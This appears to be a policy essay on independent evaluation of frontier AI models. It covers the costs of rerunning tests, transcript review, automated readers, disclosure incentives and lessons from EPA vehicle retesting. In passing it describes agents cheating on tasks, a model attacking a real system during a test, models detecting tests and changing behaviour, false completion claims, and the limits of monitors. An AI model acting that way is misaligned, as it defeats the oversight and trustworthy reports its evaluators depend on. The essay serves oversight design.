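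It is also hard to know when to stop paying for longer runs. In AISI's security tests, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so achieving three more gains of that size would make each run cost eight times as much if models used the whole allowance. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure falls while longer runs produce new successes and rises once they mostly prolong failures. It is a reasonable guide to what an attacker would get for their money, though a very rich attacker could continue past the point where the cost per success is lowest. UK AISI is trying to forecast results at high limits from cheaper runs, but has not yet solved the problem.

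### Costs that computing does not cover

The budget above leaves out several things a serious review might need, including a human comparison group. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, gives people and agents up to eight hours on each of seven problems. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that the computing for a single pass by an agent costs between $140 and $840. For the human comparison, METR used 71 attempts by experts. At eight hours each and $100 per hour, wages alone would come to $56,800. The human results can be reused for many models, as long as the tasks stay the same.

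A trial of whether a model helps people do something dangerous would need new participants for each important model. If 100 people each worked 40 hours at $50 per hour, their pay would total $200,000, not including the cost of expert graders or a laboratory. Recruitment, training, the sessions and blinded grading could easily take several months, which is a bigger obstacle than the money if the developer wants to release the model in two weeks.

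Harder security tests can require buying information about software flaws that nobody has published. A client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models for others, for a test in which models must exploit serious flaws of this kind. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, says the company would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for each flaw, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten flaws would cost more than the full rerun, and the test would lose much of its value once the software's makers repaired them.

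Secure facilities are a fixed cost, so the price per review depends on how many models are reviewed in them. An isolated computing centre that cost $3 million a year would add $200,000 to the cost of each review if it handled 15 a year. A reviewer could save this money by working on the developer's systems, but would lose some independence. AISI's incident in July is a good argument against cutting costs by letting powerful models use an ordinary internet connection.

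### Too little time and limited access

Even a well-funded reviewer may not be able to run the tests in time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection to it with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it.

METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Finishing the full rerun's 2,600 hours of staff work in that time would take about 33 people, while rereading the transcripts would take five. The computing could be just as hard to finish in time. If each of the 6,000 new runs took five hours, a reviewer would need about 180 running at all times to finish in a week. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for their tests from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines, but extra machines do not help much when the developer limits access to the model.

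These limits can also distort the result. A reviewer who runs out of time will probably cut the number of attempts, the token limit or the work on scaffolds, and cutting either of the last two tends to make a model look less capable. A developer that wants to show its model is below a danger threshold therefore has little incentive to provide faster access. The EU's power to set a minimum speed addresses this, but most other evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said of the companies, "You have to stay on their good side," and described short deadlines and limited access as results of that dependence.

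The deadline is much less of a problem when the reviewer works from records. A developer could hand over transcripts as each test finished, weeks before release, and the reviewer could read them without using the model.

Some evaluators want testing to start even earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a check just before release comes too late, because a model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. On the assumptions above, three full reruns at different stages would cost up to $1.1 million, though the second and third should need less preparation.

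### Whether automated reading saves money

Kapoor and colleagues' logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. At the prices they list for September 2025, having a model read all the logs once would have cost $250 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3,125 with GPT-5 and $37,500 with Claude Opus 4.1, excluding the charge for output. The Opus figure is almost as much as the runs themselves cost, so automated reading is inexpensive only if a cheaper model can do it well enough.

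Suppose agents cheated in 200 of the developer's 2,000 runs. An automated reader that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would flag 270 transcripts, 180 of them correctly. People could check those 270 in 135 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole set. The reader would miss 20 cases, which could change the overall score by at most one percentage point, a small error for the time saved if the goal is to correct the score.

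The same reader is much worse at detecting rare and serious behaviour. If only two of the 2,000 transcripts show a model attacking a real system, the reader produces about 100 false alarms and has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two. A second reader helps only if it makes different mistakes, and a model's plausible excuses may fool both.

The error rates in this example are invented, and a reviewer would have to measure the real ones for each kind of behaviour. To estimate how many problems the software misses, the reviewer would have to pay people to read some of the transcripts it passed. If they read 300 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the problem affects no more than about 1% of the rest. Those 150 hours of reading would cost $15,000 at the rate used above, compared with $10,000 for the automated reading. Automation lowers the cost, but the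 saving is reliable only for common, well-defined problems, and only if the budget includes this human check.

### What institutes and developers can afford

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *About* page. It has tested more than 30 advanced models in all, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. Thirty full reruns at $360,000 each would cost $10.8 million, about 12% of one year's funding. They would also take 78,000 hours of work. At 1,600 hours per person, that is a year's work for about 49 people, close to half the technical staff. The institute could afford the computing much more easily than it could spare the people, who also do research on safeguards and alignment.

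In October the UK government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. If spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year, enough to hire many more reviewers if suitable ones exist.

The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with a much smaller budget. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, and 27 full reruns would use almost all of that. The figure is old, but with a budget of that size, an American regulator would need new money to do full reruns routinely, though not to reread transcripts at $50,000 per model.

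These sums are small for the developers. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, which is probably low for the largest models now. A $360,000 rerun would be 0.4% to 0.7% of that, and the pessimistic estimate of $4.8 million would be 5% to 10%. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. Ten full reruns a year would cost $3.6 million, which roughly agrees with that guess.

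### Who would pay

Taxpayers already fund the UK institute. Public funding keeps developers from choosing or paying their reviewer, but it makes the public pay for checking some of the world's richest companies. A government can also cut the budget after one bad year.

Developers could instead pay a fee for each major release. The FDA charges about $4.6 million for an application with clinical data, almost 13 times the cost of the full rerun, although that fee supports much more than reanalysis. A fee that covered the expected cost would discourage few large developers, but it could stop a university or a small company from releasing a model. It should therefore apply only to models capable enough to need the review, or rise with the computing used in training. The regulator should collect the money and choose the reviewer, because a reviewer that developers hire directly has a reason to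 please them. Since only a handful of companies would pay, the regulator would also need reserves, or losing one of them could force it to dismiss staff.

Some developers contribute model access instead of money. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free use of its models for their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic will also offer up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Credits are a cheap way for a company to contribute because they cost less to provide than their list price. But they don't cover staff, the largest expense in the budget above, and a company can withdraw them. A legal duty to give the regulator free access would cover the same computing without depending on the company's goodwill.

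The cheapest thing a developer can contribute is its own test records. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that developers, academics, auditors and journalists pay separately for overlapping tests because most of them publish only a total, not the individual results. A developer has already paid for its 2,000 transcripts, and copying them costs almost nothing. A regulator that has the transcripts can spend its computing budget on rerunning the tasks where they raise doubts, plus a random sample of the others.

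## Reanalysis and fresh testing compared

Checking a developer's records can show whether it described its past tests correctly, while a new test can show what the model does when someone other than the developer chooses the tools, time limit and questions. Checking records here covers recomputation, reanalysis, readjudication and source verification. The table compares how well the two approaches find seven kinds of fault.

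| Fault | Checking the developer's records | Fresh testing |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | Finds it by recomputation | Misses it unless it is large |
| Favourable analytic choice | Finds it by reanalysis | Avoids the choice but may not expose it |
| Faulty grading | Finds it by readjudication | Repeats it unless the grader changes |
| Omitted runs | Finds them only with an independent list of runs | May show that the reported score is unusual |
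| Altered records | Finds some by source verification | Bypasses the records but cannot prove that anyone altered them |
| Weak elicitation | Gives clues | Finds it if the reviewer elicits more |
| Test that measures the wrong thing | May raise doubts about the tasks | Finds it only with a different test |

### The seven faults in one test

In the invented security test, the model solved 12 of 40 tasks. Suppose the developer mistyped this as 10, so its report gives 25% instead of 30%. Anyone with the individual scores can find the mistake in minutes. A new test would probably not reveal it, because scores from two different sets of 40 similar tasks vary too much by chance (the standard deviation of the difference is about ten points). For an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gap, each test would need about 1,250 tasks.

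Now suppose the developer ran every task five times and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded every time. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the developer's rule would give a score near zero, while counting a task as solved after any success would give about 83%. A reviewer can calculate both scores from the same records. A reviewer who ran a new test would use a better rule from the start, but might not learn that the developer's rule explained the gap between the two scores.

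Rerunning a test with a faulty answer key repeats the error, so the agent that passed airline tasks by doing nothing would pass them again. To catch the error, the reviewer has to read the transcripts or change the grader.

Omitted runs are harder to find because the file can look complete without them. The reviewer needs a list of runs from another source, such as a cloud provider's bill. If the developer ran the whole test ten times and reported only the lowest score, a fresh test would probably give a higher one, but better prompts could also explain the increase.

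Recomputing the results won't catch a forger who changes the transcripts, scores and totals consistently. A new test doesn't depend on the forged files, provided the developer hands over the model it actually tested. But if the new results differ from the reported ones, the difference doesn't show whether the cause was forgery, bad luck or weak elicitation.

Old logs can show that a model's score was still rising when its runs stopped, but finding out how far it would have risen requires new runs. Neither old logs nor new runs can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If the 40 tasks resemble puzzles more than real attacks, accurate records and a careful rerun will both give a 30% score that is irrelevant to real attacks.

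### How many transcripts to read

If a share *p* of the transcripts shows a fault and a reviewer reads *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty transcript is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that every transcript in the sample is clean.

| Share with the fault | Chance of finding it in five transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 56% | 19 |
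| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 |

The EU Code of Practice's minimum of five samples per test is therefore of some use for finding common faults. The broken network scanner affected six of the 40 tasks (15%), so five transcripts would include at least one of those tasks more often than not. If a model attacks a real system in one run out of a hundred, five transcripts would rarely include an attack.

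The formula also assumes that the reader recognises the fault. If a reader notices it only half the time, 598 transcripts are needed instead of 299. A small pool reduces the number slightly. If exactly 20 of 2,000 runs are faulty, reading 277 is enough.

None of these figures holds if the developer chooses the sample, because it can choose five clean transcripts. Withholding runs is worse, because if the developer removes the 20 faulty runs, the reviewer can read all 1,980 others and find no faults. The share *p* has to refer to every run that took place, so the reviewer should draw the sample from a complete, numbered list of runs.

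### Why a company might reveal bad results

Economists have a well-known argument that a sceptical audience can get a company to reveal everything. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published versions of it in 1981. They argued that if a firm can prove its product's quality but doesn't, rational customers will assume the worst.

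Suppose developers have safety evidence of five grades, from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), all equally common. They can withhold the evidence but can't fake it. If nobody reveals anything, a reviewer expects an average grade of 3, so developers with grades 4 and 5 have a reason to reveal theirs. The average among the rest is then 2, so developers with grade 3 reveal theirs too. The average falls to 1.5, and developers with grade 2 do the same. Only grade 1 evidence is still withheld, so the reviewer can infer its grade without seeing it. If the reviewer treats all missing evidence as grade 1 from the start, every developer with a higher grade has a reason to reveal it immediately.

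This argument works reasonably well for patient-level data. The FDA knows that every trial produces such data, so a company that left them out could not pretend they didn't exist. The argument fails when the reviewer doesn't know what exists, or when disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both problems as a disclosure cost that the company knows and its audience can only estimate. A company discloses if the value of its evidence, minus this cost, is at least the value the audience would assume if the company stayed silent.

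In the five-grade example, suppose disclosure is as bad for a developer as losing 0.6 of a grade, perhaps because it exposes trade secrets. A developer with grade 2 would get 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by keeping quiet, so the process stops there and grades 1 and 2 stay hidden together.

Uncertainty about what evidence exists does more damage. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove it. The reviewer can't fairly assume the worst about a silent developer, so it now assigns one an average grade of about 2.6, and developers with grades 1 and 2 benefit from staying silent. ChemoCentryx benefited from this kind of uncertainty, because a company that had never run a first analysis would also have said nothing about one. A numbered list of runs prevents developers from passing off a withheld result as a test they never ran. Confidential review addresses the other problem,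 the cost of disclosure, by lowering it. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, lower costs generally lead to more disclosure.

The argument also assumes that developers can't lie, which is where checking matters most. If nobody compares reports with the records, a developer with grade 1 can claim grade 5. Suppose a false claim is worth $10 million to a developer that cares only about money, and a regulator checks 15% of claims. If the regulator catches every false claim it checks, a penalty above about $67 million will deter the developer. If it catches only a third of them, the penalty has to exceed $200 million.

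Requiring a developer to hand over every transcript may also lead it to avoid tests likely to produce embarrassing results, since regulators can't ask for records that were never created. A duty to disclose therefore needs to come with a list of tests that every developer must run.

### When the developer picks the best sample

Selected results can still be informative. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether the highest results from a large sample are more or less informative than the same number of random results. In their model, a researcher who wants an evaluator to accept a claim collects more data than the evaluator will see and chooses what to show. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who lets a candidate choose questions from a larger batch.

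The answer depends on how the results vary. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, selective reporting helps an evaluator who expects it. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%, and scores vary around it with a standard deviation of five points. A developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, which will be about 22% on average. A reviewer who knows this can add 7.7 points back. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, because the lowest of ten normal results varies less than a single result.

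But a reviewer who thinks the developer ran the test once will underestimate the model by nearly eight points. Even the well-informed reviewer would do better with the average of all ten scores, which has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Di Tillio and colleagues found in an earlier version of the paper that selection can also harm an evaluator who expects it, particularly when extreme results are common. Crashed AI runs can produce such extremes. If one run in ten crashes and scores zero, the lowest of ten scores will usually come from a crash, and a reviewer can learn little about the model from it.

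A reviewer who can't get all the runs should at least find out how many there were, because a statement like "the model scored 22%" can't be interpreted without that number.

### How the US retests cars

US vehicle certification has long combined company and government tests. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall test, or require to be tested" new vehicles, as quoted in EPA's *Multi-Pollutant Emissions Standards for Model Years 2027 and Later*. Carmakers do most of the testing, running vehicles on rollers in a laboratory through five standard driving cycles. EPA repeats some of the tests at its own laboratory in Michigan. EPA's *Motor Vehicle Emissions and Fuel Economy Compliance (Renewal)* puts the share at 10% to 15%, while *How Vehicles Are Tested*, on the government's fuel economy website, puts it at 15% to 20%. EPA picks some vehicles at random and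 others because of a specific risk, such as new technology.

The rules give this small sample a lot of weight. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, EPA's result replaces the carmaker's, although a maker whose vehicle fails can ask for a retest. If EPA finds that its results and the maker's don't correlate, it accepts none of that maker's data for certification until the maker shows that they are valid, so one bad comparison can affect the approval of more than one vehicle. Under eCFR's *Review of fuel economy and CO2 emission data, testing by the Administrator*, EPA may test a vehicle up to four times to resolve a disagreement over fuel economy, and it rejects the vehicle if the results still conflict.

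Regulators needed both kinds of check in a case involving Hyundai and Kia. In laboratory tests, a car runs on rollers set to imitate the resistance it meets on the road. The carmaker measures that resistance by letting a car coast on a track. In 2012 EPA ran its own coasting tests on production cars and found more resistance than the two companies had reported, according to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014). A laboratory retest using the companies' figures would have repeated the error.

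EPA then examined how the companies had measured it. They had chosen favourable results from a large number of tests instead of averaging them, and in some cases had relied mostly on runs with a tailwind. This review of the old procedure explained the discrepancy that the new test had revealed. The companies denied the alleged violations, according to the consent decree (EPA (2014)), but agreed to pay a $100 million penalty in a case covering about 1.2 million vehicles.

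Retesting can miss a violation if the product recognises the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Their software detected the standard driving cycles and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. EPA could have retested every car on those cycles and found nothing. A university team raised concerns in 2014 after measuring emissions on the road, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). The rules required Volkswagen to disclose the software, but it didn't, and EPA didn't know to ask about it.

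Outside experts told the inspector general that people had assumed carmakers would be deterred from fraud by the possible penalties and the risk to their reputations. By January 2017 the US case had cost Volkswagen $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties. A large penalty is a weak deterrent if a company believes the regulator's test can't detect the offence.

EPA has since started varying the standard test cycles without notice and measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment, and these tests have caught other manufacturers. But staff numbers stayed flat while applications increased, so the extra tests added to an already growing workload.

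An AI model may be able to detect a test and change its behaviour, as Volkswagen's software did, without anyone having programmed it to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned model. In a well-designed test, the model can't tell whether it is being tested or is in real use. Repeating a developer's test exactly is a poor way to achieve this, because the repeat contains the same clues that it is a test.

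AI regulators could copy the rule on correlation. If a sample of retests differed from the developer's scores by more than chance and known differences in settings could explain, the regulator would reject all results from that test setup until the developer found the cause. Regulators shouldn't copy the practice of sampling whole products, because a leading AI developer releases only a few models a year, and checking 15% of them would leave most unexamined. It makes more sense to retest some of the tasks for every model.

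### Governments that test AI models themselves

Government institutes already do fresh testing. In late 2024 the UK institute, AISI, and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since tested many more models. In its computer-security tests, models solved some tasks only at very high token limits, so a reviewer rereading transcripts from shorter runs could not have discovered those successes.

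AISI's tests also needed the kind of review a regulator might give a developer's tests, because staff had to check the transcripts for cheating before they could trust the scores. A government's scores deserve no more automatic trust than a company's, so an institute that asks developers for raw evidence should keep its own in a form others can check. AISI is following this principle by giving METR the transcripts of its July incident.

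That incident also shows a disadvantage of fresh testing. A powerful model with an internet connection can attack someone during a new run, which can't happen when a regulator rereads a file.

### Skill, secrecy and false reassurance

Developers know their models better than any regulator, and can spend months improving prompts and tools. A government tester with two weeks may get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. This is a serious objection to relying on fresh tests alone. AISI's results show that government testers with enough computing power can elicit a good deal of capability, but not that AISI reached the limit of what those models could do.

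The objection matters less if the regulator never replaces a developer's higher score with its own lower one. The car rules are a bad model here because EPA's result replaces the manufacturer's regardless of which is higher. For a dangerous ability, the regulator should normally use the higher of two valid scores. This makes the estimate somewhat too high. If a model's true success rate is 30% and each side uses 40 different tasks, the higher of the two scores will average about 34%. That much extra caution is tolerable if the danger threshold is 40%, but a model just below the threshold should get a longer test.

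Developers can also object that secret tests are unfair, and they have a point if the regulator hides the rules as well as the questions. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a search game in which a model could declare its quest complete, but had to take a different action to actually complete it. While the rule was hidden, the model gave a false verdict in 18 of 59 games. After researchers added a sentence explaining the rule, it did so in none of 58. The experiment used only one system, but someone who saw only the first result could have mistaken confusion about the rules for dishonesty.

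A regulator can avoid this without publishing its test. The EPA Office of Inspector General thought that telling carmakers the general scope of unannounced tests, while keeping the methods secret, could improve communication and compliance. An AI regulator could publish the ability it is testing, the scoring rule and the computing limit, but not the tasks. After a bad result, the developer should be able to see the evidence and ask for a retest on new tasks.

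Regulators can also gain by announcing how much they will inspect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has properly removed data from a trained model. By committing to a level of inspection in advance, the auditor can choose that level based on how it expects the company to respond. A regulator can announce how much it will check without revealing the test questions.

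The objection to reanalysis is that it can make weak evidence look official. If a regulator announces that it has reproduced a developer's 30% figure, the public may conclude that the model is safe. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of safety claims are seriously wrong, that recomputation exposes a fifth of those, and that no check rejects a sound claim. A claim that passes recomputation would still have an 8.2% chance of being wrong, so a single narrow check can provide little reassurance. If a new test then caught half of the remaining bad claims, the chance would fall to 4.3%.

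Fresh testing has the same problem, since Volkswagen's cars also had official certificates. In both cases the regulator should publish which of the seven faults it did and did not look for. For avacopan, the FDA would have reported that it had reproduced the main result from the final dataset but had not checked for earlier locked versions.
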